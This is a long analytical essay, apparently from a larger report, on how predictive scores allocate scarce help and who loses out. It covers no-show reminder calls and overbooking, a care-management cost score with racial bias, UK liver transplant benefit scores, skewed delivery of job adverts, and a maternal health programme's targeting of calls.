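The trial's registration, *Comparing the Effectiveness of Different Appointment Reminder Methods* (Delgado), describes a two-week study and lists 32,925 patients, but the published trial ran for four weeks. Extending a trial after looking at early results makes a false positive more likely. However, a difference of 1.7 points in a sample this size is nearly seven standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

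The registration also sets a cut-off of 15% on Epic's no-show score. Yet only 11.3% of the control group missed their visits, or 13.0% excluding cancelled visits. Unless the score also counts some late cancellations, it overstated these patients' risk. A clinic that overbooked on those scores would have overfilled its sessions, whereas Penn only made some unnecessary automated calls.

Smaller reports also mostly favour outreach. *An artificial intelligence-based model to reduce the no-show rate in outpatient clinics* describes a trial at 24 clinics in which calls cut no-shows by 26.2% among the 35% of patients at highest risk. *Predicting no-show appointments in a pediatric hospital in Chile using machine learning* reports that no-shows fell by 10.3 percentage points in an eight-week experiment in which staff acted on a short list of appointments selected using the score.

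Results in routine use have been weaker. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 pilot at an English hospital trust. No-show rates fell significantly in three of nine services in the first phase and in one of four in the second. The pilot had no control group, and the three services that improved in the first phase were also trying other ways to reduce no-shows.

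One of those three called only 3% of its patients, and its no-show rate fell from 11.3% to 10.9%. For the calls alone to explain that drop, about one in eight of the patients called would have had to keep a visit they would otherwise have missed. The best rate in the American call studies above was about one in 16, so something else probably contributed.

Laverty and colleagues also observed the staff and found that clerks were often unsure whom to call or how many times to try, and that some didn't see the calls as their job. Even in the busiest services, fewer than four in ten patients got a call. Results from a trial with trained callers may therefore overstate how much a hospital would benefit from buying the same software.

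### Whether targeting beats calling everyone

None of these trials compared calling only the patients a score selected with calling everybody. They show that contacting high-risk patients is usually better than not contacting them, but they don't show whether the score was needed to choose those patients.

Untargeted reminders also reduce missed visits. In a trial of 12,000 patients of all risk levels, summarised by NEJM Clinician, 14% missed their visits after a call from staff, 17% after an automated call and 23% with no reminder. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of appointment reminders for enhancing hospital attendance* (2026) combined ten trials and found that reminders raised attendance by 11%. Oikonomidi and colleagues note that untargeted texts reduced no-shows by 25% in an earlier meta-analysis, more than the targeted texts did. That comparison is biased against targeted texts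 because the untargeted trials compared one text with none, while the targeted trial compared two texts with one.

The case for targeting high-risk patients is strongest when calls are scarce. Suppose 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a 30% risk of missing their appointment, the other 800 have a 10% risk, and calling patients prevents a fifth of the no-shows in either group. On average, a call to a high-risk patient then prevents three times as many no-shows as a call to a low-risk patient.

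| Whom the clinic calls | Calls | No-shows prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 200 patients at random | 200 | 5.6 |
| The 200 at highest risk | 200 | 12 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 28 |

When there is time for only 200 calls, using the score to choose whom to call more than doubles the benefit. Calling everyone prevents 16 more no-shows, but each takes 50 extra calls. Those calls cost much more if a scheduler makes them than if they are automated. MetroHealth said it didn't have the staff to phone everyone. Penn automated its calls and said it targeted them to spare low-risk patients another reminder.

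The assumption of a similar proportional effect has some support. *Optimizing Number and Timing of Appointment Reminders* (2018) randomised 54,066 patients of all risk levels to one or two reminders. Overall, patients sent one reminder missed 5.3% to 5.8% of visits, depending on when it went out, and patients sent two missed 4.4%. Among high-risk patients, the second reminder cut the rate from about 24% or 25% to 20.5%. Both reductions are roughly a fifth, so each extra reminder prevented three to four times as many missed visits in the high-risk group as overall.

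The content of a clinic's message may matter as much as which patients receive it. Flagel describes an Israeli trial of nine text messages in which 14.2% of patients missed their appointments after the best message and 21.1% after the standard one. This difference was larger than the one live calls made in Cleveland, and achieving it didn't require a risk score.

### Predicting risk and predicting benefit

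A no-show score estimates the probability that a patient will miss a visit. To decide whom to call, a clinic needs to know something else, which is how much the call would change that probability:

benefit = probability of a no-show without the call − probability of a no-show with it

The two can rank patients differently. In this invented example, the figures are no-show probabilities.

| Patient's main obstacle | No contact | Call | Call and free ride |
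|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets appointments | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Has no transport | 50% | 48% | 20% |
| None | 10% | 9% | 9% |

A clinic that ranks patients by risk will first call those without transport, and 100 calls will prevent two no-shows. Calling 100 forgetful patients instead would prevent 20. If the clinic can also offer rides, ranking by risk is right, because 100 patients without transport would then have 30 fewer no-shows.

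Risk limits benefit, since calling 100 patients who would miss only five visits can prevent at most five no-shows. The large trials are consistent with this. At Penn, the automated call reduced no-shows most in the highest-risk quarter of patients, and the second reminder in the 2018 trial also helped high-risk patients most. Two smaller studies suggest otherwise. In Zurich, the no-show rate in the highest-risk quarter was 30.2% in the call group and 28.3% among controls, compared with 14.5% and 19.0% in the lowest-risk quarter. In the English pilot, the one service with figures by risk band improved significantly only in the middle band. But the Zurich comparison for the highest-risk quarter has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so these results are weak evidence against the larger trials.

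For a simple reminder, then, the score seems a reasonable guide to benefit, but it is less useful for choosing between kinds of help. In a survey of 186 patients who had missed visits at Penn, the most common reason, given by 22%, was that they hadn't known about the appointment. A reminder could help them, but it wouldn't do much for somebody who can't leave work. Ruggeri, Folke and colleagues (2020) found in *Nudging New York* that the no-show rate at a network of clinics for low-income patients was 41.6% before automated reminders began and 42.1% afterwards. They also cite a trial in Philadelphia where free transport had no effect, and suggest that it might have worked if offered only to patients who said they lacked transport.

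Predicting benefit requires records in which similar patients received different help, ideally assigned at random. Flagel's closest example is a maternal health programme in India, where health workers could phone only some of the women who had enrolled for recorded health messages. The programme used past calls to estimate the effect of a new one and chose whom to phone each week. Drops in engagement were about 30% lower than in a control group, but engagement meant listening to the messages, not attending appointments.

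McMahon and colleagues propose that hospitals predict both a patient's risk of a no-show and their response to a call. This would use staff time better, but it could bring back the problem with the cheapest schedule. Suppose a call halves the risk for anyone who answers. Calls would lower the average risk by nine percentage points among patients who have a 20% risk and answer nine times in ten, but by only six points among patients who have a 40% risk and answer three times in ten. An optimiser that maximised the number of no-shows prevented would phone the first group, and the people who are hardest to reach would get no calls. The clinic could reserve some calls for them or try to reach them another way, accepting that it would prevent fewer no-shows in total.

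### Patients who never make the list

Every cut-off leaves out some people who will miss their visits. At the joint-replacement clinic mentioned earlier, *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* found about 60% of no-shows among the fifth of visits with the highest scores, so a list of that length would leave out the other 40%. The results from the 24 clinics imply that even a list of the top 35% would leave out about 45% of no-shows.

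Miscalibration affects who is offered help, as with the Black patients in Texas whose risk Epic's score understated. MetroHealth checked its model's calibration among Black and White patients before using it, which may be part of why its calls narrowed the gap.

Calibration checks can't help people the programme can't contact. Flagel points out that patients who don't speak English or who lack a stable phone or housing leave little data in outreach systems, although they often face the greatest obstacles. Penn's trial included only English and Spanish speakers who had agreed to receive texts. A clinic could reduce its dependence on the score by asking every patient at booking whether they need transport or an interpreter, and using the score only to decide who gets a further call.

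### Can outreach replace overbooking?

The effects in these trials are usually large enough to reduce the need for overbooking but too small to remove it. Among 20 high-risk patients at MetroHealth, the calls would lower the expected number of no-shows from 7.2 to 6.6, so most of the gaps would remain. A navigator who nearly halves no-shows in a clinic with a starting no-show rate of 13% comes much closer to removing the need. The Boston clinic kept its usual double-booking practice throughout its trial.

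A clinic that both overbooks and makes outreach calls has to overbook less as attendance improves, or the calls will make its waiting room more crowded. At MetroHealth's no-show rates, two patients sharing a slot would both come 45% of the time with the calls, up from 41% without them. In a possible example from the review by Oikonomidi and colleagues, doctors and managers at a Spanish hospital thought the reminder calls had succeeded but raised concerns about the extra work from fewer no-shows.

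Calls can also make some overbooking unnecessary, because when a patient cancels on the phone, the clinic can give the slot to somebody else without risking that both patients turn up. The notice is often short, however. In Boston, patients who cancelled or rescheduled did so an average of 1.9 days ahead, compared with 1.6 in the control group. Patients who don't answer miss more visits, but in Zurich 73% of them still came. Double-booking all of them would make people wait longer for having an unreliable phone.

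The endoscopy trial in the review tested a more voluntary way to overbook the gaps that remain. When the score predicted a likely no-show, researchers offered other patients a "fast track" appointment within two weeks, rather than the usual 30 days or more. Patients who took the offer got a morning or afternoon rather than a fixed time, and accepted that they might wait unusually long or have to come back another day. Clinics finished about half an hour later on days with these appointments. African American patients had about twice the odds of White patients of taking the offer, so they may have done more of the waiting here too, but they had agreed to it in return for an earlier appointment.

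## Audits of other systems that allocate by prediction

Predictive overbooking burdens the patients with the highest scores. Other systems use predictions to hand out something people want, such as a nurse's time, a donated liver, a view of a job advert or a phone call from a health worker. In the nursing, liver and advertising cases, researchers or patients have identified a group that seems to lose out. Only the advertising case closely resembles the clinic, where the harm comes from what the optimiser minimises and can occur even when every prediction is right.

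### Care management: cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to choose whom to enrol. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audits one of these scores at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

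The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it asked their doctors to consider enrolment.

The score did not use race, and it predicted its target, medical spending, well. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care in the following year cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But the programme's purpose was to help people with complex health needs. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

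Health spending depends on getting care as well as needing it. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Some of these obstacles also make people miss appointments. A patient who struggles to reach the clinic can therefore get a high no-show score, which may lead to a double-booked slot, and a low cost score, which may keep them out of the programme that could help.

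The researchers found the problem because they had the scores, the target and separate health records. If they had checked the scores only against costs, they would have found almost no racial bias. They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different target. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each model.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
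|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible and their predictions are highly correlated, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first target to the last.

The study's best-known estimate is larger, with the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rising from 17.7% to 46.5% if the bias were removed. This probably overstates what changing the prediction target could do, because it comes from a simulation that replaces White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin are equally ill. Sick White patients below the cut-off never get a place. The model that predicts chronic conditions ranks all patients together, so its figure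 of 26.7% is a better guide.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include a better version in a later release.

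Making the objective fairer would have helped less than changing what the model predicted. With a quota for Black patients, the hospital would still have picked the costliest patients within each group. A White patient who rarely sees a doctor because the clinic is two bus rides away would have stayed off the list.

Adding inputs can also make a model's ranking worse when the model predicts the wrong target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the choice of inputs in this case. If people who live near a hospital use it more but are no sicker than anybody else, adding distance to the model would improve its predictions of cost but could worsen its ranking by need.

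Even a perfect measure of need would not identify the patients who would benefit most from the programme. The programme is based on the assumption that these are the sickest patients, which may not be true. Similarly, the patients most likely to miss an appointment may not be the ones for whom a reminder call makes the most difference.

### Liver transplants: benefit counted for five years

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, changed how it allocates livers in 2018. Previously, it offered each liver to a transplant centre in the donor's area, and the centre chose a patient mainly by need. Now it offers livers from donors who died of brain injury, about half of all donor livers, to named adults on a national list. The rest come from donors whose hearts stopped, and doctors at the nearest centre decide who gets them.

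The national scheme ranks most patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* describes its inputs as 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. One statistical model predicts survival on the waiting list and another predicts survival after a transplant, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain. The score is roughly

benefit = expected years alive in the next five with this liver − expected years alive in the next five without it

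The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

The NHS chose this objective after considering two alternatives, according to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity. One was to treat the sickest people first, and the other was to give livers to those likely to live longest after a transplant. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports on a simulation that compared all three objectives with the old system. According to the review, allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life.

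#### The charge about age

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a statement signed by seven patient organisations, argues that the five-year limit understates the benefit to younger people. PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties.

An invented example with known lifespans shows the effect of the limit.

| Patient | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with one | Gain within five years | Full gain |
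|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 3.5 | 30 | 1.5 | 26.5 |
| Older | 2.5 | 12 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain nearly three times as many years of life from it. The score counts survival only up to five years, and both patients would live longer than that with a transplant, so their scores depend only on how soon they would die without one. Real patients' survival is less certain, but NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025* puts five-year survival after a planned adult transplant at 83%. With survival that high, a five-year benefit score may rank patients much as a score for need would.

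The five-year limit is probably only part of the problem. The charities quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that the algorithm gives older patients a higher predicted benefit. Even some older patients who weren't ill enough to qualify for the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients in urgent need. Part of that comparison is hypothetical, since patients below the minimum level of illness don't normally join the list. Still, the limit alone shouldn't put a mildly ill patient ahead of one who may die soon. The result suggests that the model gives age too much weight when it predicts who will die without a transplant. That would be an error in the prediction as well as in the measure of benefit.

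#### The reply and the present position

The transplant authorities justify the scheme by its effect on total survival. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the change should increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The charities accept that fewer people have died while waiting, that the scheme never aimed to equalise waits between groups, and that its designers lacked longer-term data when they chose the five-year period.

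NHS Blood and Transplant has also changed the score. It updated the estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was already in hospital. PSC Support mentions another adjustment, to address an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer.

A formal review has since recommended larger changes. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the draft report, says the review linked PSC patients' longer waits to the weighting of age. The draft recommended an appeals process and a score based on need, with measures of quality of life, and said the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. In *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025), NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe, a critic of the current score, was one of Attia's co-authors.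 Patients may still have to wait for the benefits, since PSC Support complains that some earlier agreed adjustments had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

A score based on need wouldn't necessarily help younger patients. In the example, the older patient would die a year sooner without a transplant, so a need-based score also ranks that patient first. How the score treats age may therefore matter more than whether it measures benefit or need. Counting every year of life gained would help younger patients much more, but it would require predictions decades ahead, and older patients might rarely reach the top of the list. Better survival data can improve the predictions, but people would still have to decide how much priority to give someone for having more years to gain.

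### Job adverts: some people cost more to reach

An advertiser on a social network chooses an audience and a budget. The platform then predicts how each user will respond and runs an auction for each chance to show an advert. Its optimiser therefore largely determines which users in the chosen audience see the advert.

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) tested an advert for careers in science and technology that was open equally to men and women. More men than women saw it, even though women who saw it were at least as likely to click. They attribute the gap to other advertisers competing to reach young women, which raises the price of showing them adverts, so an algorithm that minimises cost shows the advert to more men.

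Suppose it costs 5 cents to show an advert to a man and 10 cents to show it to a woman, and that 1% of the men and 1.2% of the women who see it click.

| How the platform spends $100 | Views by men | Views by women | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get the most clicks | 2,000 | 0 | 20 |
| To give men and women equal views | 667 | 667 | 14.7 |

Women are more interested in the ad, and the platform's predictions are exactly right, but a click from a woman costs $8.33 and a click from a man costs $5. The platform's optimiser responds to that price difference. Similarly, the clinic's optimiser makes likely no-shows wait because a minute of their waiting adds less to the schedule cost. In both cases, the difference in cost happens to follow group lines.

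Predictions can contribute to skew in who sees an advert. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali and colleagues ran broadly targeted adverts on Facebook. They found that an advert's budget and content each changed who saw it, and they attribute the skew to market effects, the platform's financial optimisation and its predictions of relevance. Their adverts for lumber jobs went mostly to White men, while those for taxi jobs, with the same target audience, went mostly to Black users. Advertisers would not have noticed this from their own settings, but the researchers found it by running otherwise comparable adverts and measuring who received them.

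These predictions of relevance are harder to judge than a difference in price. Men may click more often on adverts for lumber jobs, but a platform that shows the adverts mostly to men collects little data on the women who might have applied, just as police who patrol one area collect little data on crime elsewhere.

The first legal remedy restricted targeting by advertisers, which doesn't prevent the optimiser from skewing delivery. In 2019, Facebook agreed to stop American advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit adverts by sex, age or postcode. This also stops an employer from correcting the skew with a separate campaign aimed at women. After a federal housing case, Facebook's parent company, Meta, introduced a system in 2023 that adjusts the delivery of housing adverts so that the audience who sees them more closely matches the eligible audience by sex and estimated race. Meta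 said it would extend the system to job and credit adverts.

That amounts to capping the gap between groups, which is also one of the fair objectives a clinic could use. It works whether the skew comes from price or from predicted relevance. In the example, however, equalising views reduces clicks by 27%, and either the employer or the platform has to bear that loss. The loss depends on the prices, and it would be much smaller if women's views cost only slightly more than men's.

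### Maternal health: too few calls

The non-profit ARMMAN runs the Indian maternal health programme described earlier, in which women enrol to receive recorded messages. Many stop listening, and health workers can phone only some of them.

The programme's first models predicted who would drop out. In *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021) analysed the call records of more than 300,000 women and reported a 61% improvement in engagement in a pilot that acted on the predictions. They then turned to a method that estimates the effect of a call.

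A restless multi-armed bandit models many changing cases when a decision-maker can act on only a few at a time. Here, in its simplest form, each woman is either engaged or not engaged. The model needs four probabilities for each woman, her chances of being engaged next week from either state, with and without a call. It ranks women by how much a call now would increase their listening, including in later weeks, and health workers phone those at the top.

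The 30% reduction in engagement drops mentioned earlier comes from *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), Mate and colleagues' test of this method. According to Flagel, the test included 23,003 women in three groups. In one group, health workers called women in a fixed rotation, which did little to keep them listening. This suggests that the choice of whom to call mattered. The no-show trials did not include a comparison like this.

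Listening to messages is a stand-in for better health, so the programme could have repeated the care-management mistake. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) later linked the calls to changes in behaviour, such as taking supplements after birth. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), which covers five years of the project, also reports statistically significant improvements in important maternal health behaviours. These results make engagement a more credible target, though better health behaviour does not guarantee fewer deaths or complications.

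No audit here has shown that a particular group loses out, but the method could easily cause this. Suppose 100 women have their own phones and another 100 each share a phone with their family. A call raises the chance of listening next week from 40% to 70% for the first group, and from 20% to 35% for the second.

| Calls | Own phone, listening | Shared phone, listening | Total listening |
|---|---|---|---|
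| None | 40% | 20% | 60 |
| 100, for the most listeners | 70% | 20% | 90 |
| 100, split equally | 55% | 27.5% | 82.5 |
| 100, for the worst-off group | 40% | 35% | 75 |
| 200, one for each woman | 70% | 35% | 105 |

In the example, the optimiser gives every call to women with their own phones. A different objective can redirect calls to women without their own phones, but the redirected calls help half as many women. Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits*, propose dividing the calls between groups while the model is still learning who responds. In their tests on synthetic and real data, equity improved greatly with little loss in total benefit. The loss in the example is much larger because calls are much less effective for one group.

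With 200 calls, the programme can call every woman. But the calls widen the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 35, because they work better for women with their own phones. To close the gap, the programme would need to offer women who share a phone another kind of help, such as a visit or a call at an hour when they have the phone.

### Which remedy fits which system

Some harm would remain even if each system predicted its stated target perfectly. The care-management score would still favour people who spend more over people who need more. The liver score would stop misjudging older patients' risk but would still ignore survival beyond five years. Job adverts would still go to whoever is cheaper to reach, and ARMMAN would still run out of calls. Better accuracy alone would therefore do little to reduce the harm, except perhaps in liver allocation.

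| System | A better objective | A different prediction | More capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care management | Limited, since a quota keeps the wrong ranking within each group | The main remedy | Adds places, but in the wrong order |
| Livers | Can count later years or give priority to need | Can correct the weight on age | Reduces the number who go without |
| Job adverts | The main remedy | Helps only with errors in predicted relevance | A larger budget can buy the dearer views |
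| Maternal health | Changes who goes without | Helps if estimates of a call's effect are poor | The main remedy |
| Overbooked clinic | The main remedy for uneven waits | Deleting inputs leaves part of the gap | More slots reduce waiting but add idle time |

Capacity can be easier to increase than it seems in an argument about fairness. NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* describes a technique that lets surgeons assess a donor's liver before they remove it. Eight of the UK's ten retrieval centres could offer it, but only about three used it regularly. The government agreed to fund routine use from April 2026. The NHS will still have to decide how to rank a 30-year-old against a 65-year-old, but with more livers available, the person ranked second is less likely to die waiting.

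### The case against deciding by predicted outcome

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that fixing these systems one at a time misses a more general problem. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to build a decision rule that predicts something about a person's future. Their examples include COMPAS, an American score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They argue that such systems share flaws that are hard to fix technically and that cancel out the promised benefits. They conclude that people should treat any such system as illegitimate by default unless its developer explains how it avoids those flaws.

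In the journal version, Wang and colleagues test the argument against 387 reports, articles and other documents. They object partly that the systems don't meet their developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The measured target often differs from what matters, a person's future is often hard to predict, and even a good prediction may not show which decision would help. People also start to respond to the rule, and they may have no practical way to contest it.

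Several of these flaws appear in the four cases. The care-management score had the wrong target. Liver patients couldn't work out their own priority or appeal against it, so PSC Support wants a public tool for calculating scores. ARMMAN's system is better because it predicts the effect of a call and its developers tested the calls in the field. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) recommends the same shift, from isolated prediction tasks to the design and evaluation of whole interventions.

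The usual reply to such audits is that someone still has to decide who gets the nurse or the liver, and human decisions may be worse. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that ranking New York defendants by predicted risk could reduce jailing by up to 42% compared with judges' decisions, with no increase in the outcomes the judges were trying to prevent. This was a simulation, but it compared the algorithm with the judges it would replace, and a list of an algorithm's flaws doesn't include that comparison.

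In the care-management audit, doctors could use their own judgement about whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients who joined were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little of the bias. This isn't a clean test of human judgement, because the doctors saw patients whom the score had already selected, and administrative rules also affected enrolment.

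Simple rules that don't use prediction can be unfair too. Until December 2026, the UK placed children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. Children waited five times as long as adults, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). NHS Blood and Transplant changed the rule after pressure from doctors and families. The old rule was probably easier to challenge than the liver score because anyone could see what it did.

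Human discretion sometimes helps the people whom a score disadvantages. PSC Support describes livers allocated by local doctors as a "lifeline" for some patients, because doctors can consider long waits and severe symptoms that the national score misses. It wants doctors to keep that discretion until the new national scheme has proved fair.

The reply therefore works better against a blanket ban than against Wang and colleagues' actual position, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. ARMMAN could meet much of that burden with its field study. The care-management score could not have met it in 2019, because predicting cost well was no evidence that it found the people who needed care. To provide equivalent evidence, a clinic that wants to double-book by no-show score would have to measure waits under predictive overbooking and compare them with waits under flat overbooking and no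 overbooking.
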